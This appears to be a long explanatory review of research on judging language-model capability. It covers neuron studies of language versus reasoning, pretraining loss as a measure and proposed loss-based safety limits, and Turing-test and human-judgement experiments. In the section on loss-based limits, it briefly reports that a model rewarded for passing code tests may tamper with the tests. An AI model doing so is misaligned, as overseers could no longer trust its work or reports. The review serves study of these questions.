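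The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the separation. Nine of the formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic in various formats, and seven of the physical ones use the same template, so some neurons may respond to similar wording rather than a shared kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks automatically in two ways, by shared neurons and by similarity of text. The groups based on neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The groups based on text scored no more than 0.39.

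In the same analysis, GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, chose correctly on both versions of a language problem 77% of the time, but did so on fewer than 10% of reasoning problems. It usually failed these because it preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that similar wording alone does not produce the finer divisions. However, GPT-2 is only one weak model, and it differs from the others in size, age and training as well as in reasoning ability.

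In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped the larger components of three Llama 2 models by the skills they seemed to support. These groups did not match the categories that psychologists use. Further training of the components linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number of randomly chosen components, and training the whole model worked best.

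These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, who found that neurons for different domains mostly sit in the same middle and late layers. A component can contain thousands of neurons, so specialised neurons could be mixed together in components that look general. The training result also concerns where a model can most easily learn something new, which may not be where it already does the task.

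Han and colleagues suggest that separation arises because different computations would otherwise interfere. Neuroscientists have also proposed that the brain separates its functions to save energy by using only a few neurons at a time. Training does not reward an LLM for keeping neurons inactive, so saving energy cannot be the only possible cause. LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so they are not a fully independent comparison, but the result makes it less likely that the human division is only an accident of evolution.

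### Which abilities appear first

A finished model may have separate parts for language and reasoning even if it acquired both at the same time. To see when each ability appears, researchers test saved copies of a model from different stages of training. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested 34 copies of each of eight Pythia models, saved over the course of training on about 300 billion tokens of text.

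Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the way through training. Functional competence, measured with questions on science, social situations and everyday physics, appeared later and continued to grow. The three smallest models never beat chance on many of the functional tests. Untrained models, whose connections were still random, scored above chance on the grammar tests but not on the functional ones, so a modest grammar score is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

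AlKhamissi and colleagues also measured how well each copy's activations predicted activity in the human language network when people read or heard the same text. The match improved sharply early in training, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and then levelled off. It followed formal competence more closely than functional competence. For about the first 2 billion tokens, copies that were better at predicting text also matched the brain better, but this relationship later faded. Much of what the models learned afterwards apparently had little to do with what the brain's language areas do.

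Some of the delay in functional competence could come from the tests. A question scored only as right or wrong can hide gradual improvement, and a reading question may require more than choosing between two sentences. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* partly avoids the second problem by testing grammar and arithmetic in the same format. The model has to find the correct member of a pair, such as "36 × 41 = 1476" and "36 × 41 = 1486". As OLMo 2 learned grammar, its activations began to predict activity in the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas are, better than in the right. Arithmetic scores did not improve at the same time, even though the test format was the same.

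These studies followed pretraining in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They show that good grammar can come long before useful reasoning, but not how long the gap lasts in the largest models. Developers normally release a model at the end of training, so a fluent model with little reasoning ability is more likely to be small than unfinished.

### Fluent answers from a damaged model

In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. The intact model answered correctly in good English. With its language neurons disabled, it still got the physics right but made mistakes in grammar and word forms. With its physical-reasoning neurons disabled instead, it wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return more closely to its original length.

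This comparison used a single question, and Han and colleagues disabled 5% of neurons to make the effects visible. But someone who judged only the grammar would have rated the intact model and the one with damaged reasoning about equally. Well-formed prose was therefore almost no evidence here that physical reasoning was working (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

Companies do not release chatbots with their reasoning neurons disabled, so the example is little evidence of how common such failures are. But it undermines Descartes's assumption that flexible speech and flexible action come from one faculty. Without that assumption, fluency is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that training usually produces both.

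The experiments also count against dismissing LLMs as having only language. The larger models contain neurons that matter a great deal for arithmetic and logic but very little for grammar, which would be unexpected if the models could only arrange words grammatically. Disabling such neurons lowered scores on other formal reasoning tasks by 32 points. GPT-2 comes closer to having language alone, and the larger models differ from it in what they can do and in how functions are distributed across their neurons.

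In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) found related evidence by comparing models with brain scans. They used prompts or further training to steer three models towards one of six domains, such as numbers or social life. They then tested which version best predicted activity in the brain regions for each domain, most of which lie outside the language network. The matching version did better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and set of scans, and reliably in 12. Irrelevant changes, such as training a model on pirate English, had no comparable effect.

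A simple prompt was enough to produce the shift, so the models had probably already learned something about these domains from text. This doesn't show that they can reason about the domains, because a model can represent the difference between a social story and a numerical one without being able to solve a problem about either.

Finding specialised neurons does not prove that a model reasons. A model asked whether a rubber duck floats might recall a stored fact or work out the answer from the duck's weight and volume. Either process could depend on neurons that have no effect on grammar. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test the model on unfamiliar problems, such as the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet that Mitchell and Lewis used.

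Han and colleagues also kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, and required it to succeed on at least 60% of the pairs in a task. This makes sense because researchers can't find the source of an ability that a model lacks. But the results therefore describe how models succeed, and can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

These studies used open models that are now well behind the leading ones, because outside researchers usually cannot inspect the neurons of the most capable models. Those models may be organised differently. The tasks also required only a word, a number or a brief phrase as an answer, with no written working. When a model writes out its reasoning, each step becomes part of the input for the next. Damage to the neurons that handle language could therefore garble an early step and spoil a later conclusion, even if separate neurons handle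 the reasoning within each step.

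## Text prediction as a measure of capability

A model can write fluently and still predict text badly, because predicting well requires giving a high probability to the words a particular writer actually used next, not just producing a natural continuation. For example, "The capital of Burkina Faso is Paris" is as fluent as the true sentence, but a model that gave "Paris" a high probability there would be bad at predicting the text of an encyclopedia.

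The Pythia models' grammar scores levelled off after little more than 1% of their training. Text prediction keeps improving for much longer, and OpenAI's newest models are still getting better at it. Measuring prediction can therefore distinguish between models whose prose looks equally good. Some senior researchers treat prediction as a measure of intelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist wants AI companies to base safety limits partly on it.

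### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score these predictions with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", researchers look up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" and take its negative natural logarithm. They do the same for the other tokens and average the results. The average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity:

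loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and p₁ is the probability it gave to the first of them. Suppose a model gave 10% to "really", 40% to "like" and 2% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.91, so the loss, which is their average, is 2.38 and the perplexity is about 10.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 11 equally likely words each time.

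A given fall in loss cuts perplexity by the same percentage, whatever the starting point. If loss falls by 0.022, perplexity falls by about 2%, because e^−0.022 is 0.978. If loss falls by 0.156, perplexity falls by about 14%.

Loss cannot reach zero on ordinary text, because writers make choices that nobody could foresee. It has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the text + error in the model's probabilities

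Part of a language model's loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and the rest comes from what the model hasn't learned. Only the second part can shrink, and nobody knows exactly how large the first part is. A small fall in loss could therefore be a large share of the reduction still possible.

Losses are hard to compare between different companies' models, because the models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 150 for each. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.60 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, but companies also test on different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others.

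### Why prediction might require intelligence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most techniques used to build AI systems only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to compress or, equivalently, predict a very large body of data.

Prediction and compression are equivalent because likely tokens can have short codes and surprising ones long codes. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits under the best possible code. With a model whose loss is 0.693 nats per token, each token takes one bit on average, so a million tokens would fit in about 125 kilobytes. If the loss fell by 0.156 nats, the file would shrink to about 97 kilobytes. These figures leave out the model, which the recipient needs to unpack the file.

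Compressing data means finding patterns in it. For example, a table might list how long a ball takes to fall from different heights. A model that has not learned how gravity works has to spread its probability over many possible times, while one that has can predict each entry. Memorising the training data would not give the same result, because researchers measure loss on text outside it. The same reasoning applies to a proof, a chess game or a computer program. A model that represents the process that produced the text well will predict new examples better.

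According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind that model drew on Solomonoff induction in thinking about pretraining. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The team also preferred loss to benchmark scores as a measure of progress.

The argument makes it plausible that near-perfect prediction would require great ability. It is less helpful for interpreting a particular improvement. Loss is an average and most tokens are routine, so a small fall in loss can come from an important new ability or from slightly better prediction of routine tokens. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token document depends on a hard calculation. A model that cannot do the calculation gives the right token a probability of 1%, and a model that can gives it 99%. If they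 predict everything else equally well, their losses differ by only 0.0046. A model could improve by the same amount if it raised the probability of every correct token by about 0.5% of its previous value.

Predicting an answer is different from giving a correct one. If the writer of a forum post keeps getting sums wrong, the best prediction is another wrong sum. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge, and later training as letting the model access it.

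In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that people were worse at guessing the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, although they could reason far better than that model. So while loss can help to rank models, no level of loss corresponds to human ability, and it cannot show that a model has reached AGI.

### Forecasting abilities from loss

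For models that have only been pretrained, loss predicts test scores fairly well. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to estimate how loss on a task depends on a model's size and amount of training text, and then how accuracy depends on that loss. Its accuracy forecasts for two larger models were off by 4 percentage points on average, and by less than 2 points on four tests, including a broad exam called MMLU.

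Loss may not be necessary for such forecasts. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores directly from the training budget. They found that this extrapolated better to larger models than the two-step method did.

Both methods predict scores on existing tests. Predicting which new abilities will appear is harder, partly because models can score no better than chance on a difficult test until their loss falls below a certain level. One commenter in the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* argued that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Many researchers were instead impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

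The same problem remains at much lower losses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's loss data that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

AI companies rarely publish their models' prediction losses. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki released the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. The data therefore measure how well the models predict code rather than ordinary prose. Code is still a demanding test, since predicting the next line of a program can require working out what the program does.

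Two days later, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the losses. The first falls by 0.022 a year from 2022, and the second falls by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for this ratio as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

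The speed-up is surprising because loss normally becomes harder to reduce. Researchers describe the usual pattern with a scaling law:

loss = E + A / C^α

C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05 in a 2020 paper. If the removable part of the loss starts at 1.00, three successive tenfold increases in computing power then reduce it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Each increase removes less than the one before, so progress should slow if computing power grows at a steady rate, unless training methods also improve.

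Some of the change might come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz says the figures might not correct for a new way of splitting text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. This could have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it would not by itself explain a break in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

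Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one collection well usually predicted the others well too, which is some evidence against this possibility. OpenAI's models may differ from these, but the choice of code is probably not the whole explanation.

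The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI resumed large pretraining runs. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing power it had acquired in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for a very large training run, which outsiders think takes three to four months. gw does not claim this is certain, but criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

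Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), partly supports this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. A backlog at OpenAI would explain why its loss curve changed more sharply, but not why Anthropic's loss would also have fallen faster.

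The loss may also be falling faster because AI systems now help to improve AI training. Pachocki thinks they could contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog, whereas help from AI could sustain the faster rate. With less than a year of data since the break, it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

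### Equal loss and unequal ability

The clearest evidence against measuring capability by loss alone comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores fit the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best ECI score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress.

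Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (RL). Loss cannot show this gain because researchers measure loss on the base model, before RL begins. Techkoll reports that Kaplan likewise says large-scale RL in general has raised capability a great deal, as measured by the ECI among other measures, while barely changing loss.

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from step-by-step reasoning and later stages of training. Someone who tracked only loss would have thought that OpenAI's models had almost stopped improving.

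Capability and loss also began improving faster at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present), a pseudonymous AI commentator notes that the best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. OpenAI's models drove this change, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when its ECI scores accelerated. The ECI showed no matching acceleration when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

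METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a 5 December research note, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that a model's benchmark scores depend on both how well its base model predicts text and how well it uses a long output. A model that uses extra tokens well can try several approaches, check its work and correct mistakes. How much each factor contributes has varied across OpenAI's models over time. The ECI and METR's capability index both allow long outputs, so a model's score on either can rise without much change in loss.

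A simplified example shows how much correcting mistakes could improve a model's performance on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the model never corrects its mistakes, it succeeds about 37% of the time. If it learns to notice and fix half of them, its success rate rises to about 61%, even though its first attempt at each step is no better.

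Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports evidence consistent with this explanation. Within a few months, developers increased their use of RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and they were given more computing power when answering. Capability accelerated at about the same time on most of Epoch AI's measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so models have less opportunity to benefit from extended trial and error. Epoch AI also suggests that RL training has not focused on tasks of this kind.

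METR's explanation is still a hypothesis, and it appeared in a note that received less review than METR's reports do. The choice of units may also partly explain the missing break. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. ECI points depend on modelling assumptions too. A sevenfold speed-up in loss does not mean a sevenfold speed-up in capability, and it might not produce a visible bend in the ECI even if the better base models are much more useful.

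Loss still helps predict capability when researchers account for later training. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of the 19 open models from the finished models' release dates and their base models' loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. Together these explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points for each year later that a model was released. Release date is a rough stand-in for improvements in RL and reasoning, so this result suggests that later training matters as well as loss.

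### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the data to support a safety proposal under which AI companies would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said agreeing on common limits would be wise. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the data and called perplexity a natural measure for many such schemes.

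Loss has some advantages as a measure of capability. Developers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before RL turns the base model into a more capable system, and Kaplan says it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Benchmarks become obsolete when models reach the maximum score, but loss has no obvious maximum. Lorica notes that loss has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have stopped being useful.

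A limit on loss also accounts for better training methods, while a limit on computing power does not. If a new method let a company reach the same loss with half the computing power, a limit on computing power would allow a better model than intended, but a limit on loss would still apply at the same level of prediction. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred loss to computing power because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

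Kaplan also wants to slow down when safety work falls behind, and to prevent AI systems from building better AI systems without human oversight (recursive self-improvement). But he argues that limits based on loss have serious drawbacks. The most basic is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit that allowed OpenAI to build GPT-4o would also have allowed it to build o3.

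Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would lead companies to try to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a test may learn to tamper with the test instead of fixing the code. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. They might then advance quickly once the limit rose, which would undo some of the delay.

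Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Loss is a better measure of what pretraining achieves than computing power, but both measure only pretraining.

Ivanov's analysis gives a rough idea of how much progress could slow if loss stopped falling. The best ECI score among open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year. At the same loss, being released a year later was associated with a gain of 6.9 points. Progress might therefore continue at 52% of its usual speed (margin of error 35% to 75%). At that speed, a gain of 22 points, the same as from GPT-4o to o3, would take a little over three years instead of less than two.

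This probably overstates the limit's effect. During the period Ivanov studied, companies could improve both pretraining and RL. Under a limit, they would have a reason to move researchers and computing power to RL, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than before. But RL might bring smaller gains if base models stopped improving. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, and argues that a partial slowdown could still be worthwhile.

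These problems make loss better at detecting some dangers than at ruling them out. An unusually low loss is a good reason to expect a model to be capable after further training, and to prepare safeguards before that training starts. A loss above the limit is much weaker evidence that the finished model is safe, since RL can add the equivalent of more than a year of progress. A limit should therefore also depend on tests of the finished model, and apply as soon as either measure reaches it. Pachocki's proposal allows this because it includes measurements other than loss. Kaplan says a complete scheme would need to reduce the drawbacks of loss, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had already said it preferred capability tests.

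Companies would also need to measure loss in the same way. OpenAI used its own private code and Anthropic used different data, so outsiders cannot compare the two curves directly or repeat the measurements. Mowshowitz argues that this is acceptable at first, because each company's own trend is informative. A shared limit would require comparable results. To get them, an independent body could keep a secret collection of new text and measure each base model's loss per character on it, so that differences in tokens and test data would not distort the comparison.

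Companies could still make a model's loss higher than its ability would suggest. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could be extremely capable at everything else. A regulator would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one unless it also tested what the finished model could do.

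## How people judge fluent machines

Most people judge a chatbot by talking to it and never see its loss or benchmark scores. They often decide what to use it for based on those conversations. Researchers have tested how good these judgements are. The results depend on the people as well as the machine, so a machine can score well because it is capable or because its judges are easy to fool.

### Why fluent text suggests a mind

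Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova, two of the researchers who separated formal from functional competence, wrote in The Conversation that people automatically build a mental model of whoever they are talking to, using the speaker's words to infer their goals, feelings and beliefs. This saves a lot of effort when the speaker is a person, but with a language model, they argue, it builds a picture of a mind "out of thin air".

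When GPT-3 was asked to continue a sentence about peanut butter and pineapples, it praised the mix of sweet and savoury flavours, as if it had tried them. When it was given a sentence about why peanut butter and feathers taste great together, it said that both have a nutty flavour. The English was equally good both times, so it didn't help a reader tell the sensible answer from the absurd one.

People made this mistake with much simpler programs. Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, searched for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few messages with it.

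In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA had become sentient, largely because it wrote eloquently about its feelings. In the transcript he published, Lemoine asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly will tend to accept the premise of such a question. Soon afterwards, the researcher Janelle Shane got GPT-3 to describe, just as readily, what it was like to be a squirrel.

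The same habit leads people to underestimate one another. Mahowald and Ivanova note that listeners often think people with foreign accents are less intelligent, and that similar prejudices affect people who stutter, use a sign language or speak a low-prestige dialect.

### A modern Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a controlled version of Turing's game. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Someone guessing at random would pick the machine as the person 50% of the time, so Jones and Bergen used that as the pass mark.

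The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, either as an interrogator or as a person the interrogator had to identify.

Some models received only a basic prompt stating that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also received a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

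| System | With persona prompt | Without persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| Eliza | Not applicable | 23% |

When prompted to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people were. Without that prompt, its rate fell by 37 percentage points and it clearly failed the Turing test. The prompt did not make GPT-4.5 better at mathematics or science, so the drop shows that the test depends heavily on style.

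Ability still made some difference. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 did 17 points better than Llama, and Eliza could not have followed such instructions. But playing a character is only one ability, and the test is a poor guide to others. GPT-4o could write computer programs and answer questions on almost any subject, yet interrogators judged it human slightly less often than Eliza. Being mistaken for a person was therefore almost worthless as evidence that a system was GPT-4o rather than Eliza, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. Interrogators in the 2020s may have expected a machine to be more articulate and helpful than Eliza is.

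A suitable persona can also lower a judge's expectations. In 2014, long before modern language models existed, the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues suggest in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that this made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. They found a similar tactic in one of the earlier experiments by Jones and Bergen, who prompted GPT-4 to be bad at maths and not very knowledgeable.

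Bergen accepts much of this criticism. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would. Passing is therefore good evidence that a model can deceive strangers in a short chat. That ability has obvious criminal uses, but it is much narrower than general capability.

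### What the judges noticed

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, sums and chess, but most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that they asked about daily activities, opinions and emotional experiences. They tended to pick as human a partner who made small typing errors, seemed not to know about a topic, or answered directly without sounding formal. Seeming ignorant therefore counted in a machine's favour, when a test of capability should count it against the machine.

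Judges behaved similarly in an earlier version of the experiment, in which they talked to only one partner at a time. Jones and Bergen report in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that judges based 35% of their decisions mainly on linguistic style and another 27% on social and emotional traits. They judged real people to be human only 66% of the time, which suggests that many judges were suspicious of everyone.

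A Finnish study tested whether those judgements of style were accurate. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In each of 36 games, a judge questioned a person and the model, saw both answers side by side, and explained each guess. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

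They measured accuracy with an identification ratio:

ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means the judges were right every time, 0 means they did no better than random guessing, and a negative ratio means they were wrong more often than right. The ratio for the final decisions was 0.03. This does not prove the model was indistinguishable from a person, because with only 36 games, the data are also compatible with judges being right almost two-thirds of the time.

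When judges relied on language, the ratio was −0.35. It was 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Judges mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 guesses, always as a sign of a person. Only 2 of those guesses were right, and 15 were wrong.

In one game, the judge asked what advice the players would give their 10-year-old selves. One answer was not to worry so much about what others think. The other was to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The model wrote the first answer, but the judge took it for the human's because it was missing a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

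In earlier studies, where people pretended to belong to a group, language had been the most reliable way to catch the impostors. A person usually needs years in a community to pick up its casual speech. ChatGPT 5.2 had learned to imitate that speech from text, so a cue that works well for catching human impostors misled the judges.

The Finnish result also weakens Bergen's suggestion that models can appear human but may not know how to without human guidance. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own persona prompt, and it recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and occasional evasive replies. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. That instruction may have helped, because judges could no longer spot the model by its long replies.

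### Longer tests and better judges

Jones and Bergen ran 15-minute conversations with 205 new participants to test critics' claim that five minutes of small talk is an easy test and a longer one would expose the machines. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. With the persona prompt, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%, the same as Llama's score in the five-minute test. Eliza's score fell to 17%. The extra time seems to have helped interrogators identify a very simple program but not a language model. GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, although it was far more capable on standard benchmarks.

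Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they removed the time limit. Interrogators at a New Zealand university typed to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. They correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers concluded that claims of a pass were premature and suggested that short time limits might explain the earlier successes.

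Their own data give little support to that explanation, because game length did not reliably predict whether the interrogator was right. They also used an older model and prompted it to answer in formal language. Formality was one reason Jones and Bergen's interrogators suspected a machine. The model and its prompt probably explain more of the difference than the time limit does, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

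Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game that Turing used as his standard, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. If the same figure applied to Jones and Bergen's participants, GPT-4.5 with its persona would have beaten Turing's standard easily, while GPT-5 and Llama would have roughly matched it.

Other research also suggests that longer conversations are not necessarily harder tests. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that the length of AI-written group discussions had no reliable effect on how often people recognised them. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked an average of only about five questions. A judge's questions and knowledge of what to look for may matter more than the length of the conversation.

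Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared readers with different amounts of experience with language models. Four people who rarely or never used the models for writing labelled 57% of AI-written articles as AI, but also 52% of human-written ones. Their AI label therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, though they felt confident in it. Five people who often used them for writing labelled 93% of the AI articles as AI and about 4% of the human ones, a ratio of about 23. The majority vote of these five was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles.

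The inexperienced readers thought people write more grammatically than machines, while the experienced ones knew that machines write more grammatically. The five experienced readers were not equally accurate. One caught nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but missed most of those by o1-Pro, a newer model, because that reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

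Software can also detect differences between models' messages and people's that human interrogators miss. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 of Jones and Bergen's transcript pairs to automatic judges. The original interrogators had been right 69% of the time when the model had no persona and 40% when it had one. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time without the persona and 59% with it. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time overall, and the persona barely affected its accuracy.

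These results support the common reply that interrogation by trained judges is a much harder test than casual chat, but they show that it is a harder test of a machine's ability to pass as human. The experienced readers recognised nearly all of the articles by o1-Pro, one of the most capable models of its time. Recognising a machine by its favourite words does not show what else it can do.

A trained judge who wants to measure capability should let the model stop pretending to be a person, because the pretence makes it hide its skills. Knowing that it is a machine, the judge can set it unfamiliar problems, ask follow-up questions and check the answers. This is closer to the thorough questioning Turing and Dennett had in mind, and success at it would be much better evidence of general ability.

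### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who use a chatbot usually know it is a machine, and need to know whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can tell this from the text alone. They showed 301 participants an LLM's answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants did not know enough about the exam subjects to check the answers.

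Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that participants would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. With the models' normal explanations, participants averaged about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

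In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies contained only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies.

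Participants did give lower ratings when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were better at spotting wrong answers in cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. Text can therefore be good evidence that an answer is right if a developer makes it reflect the model's uncertainty.

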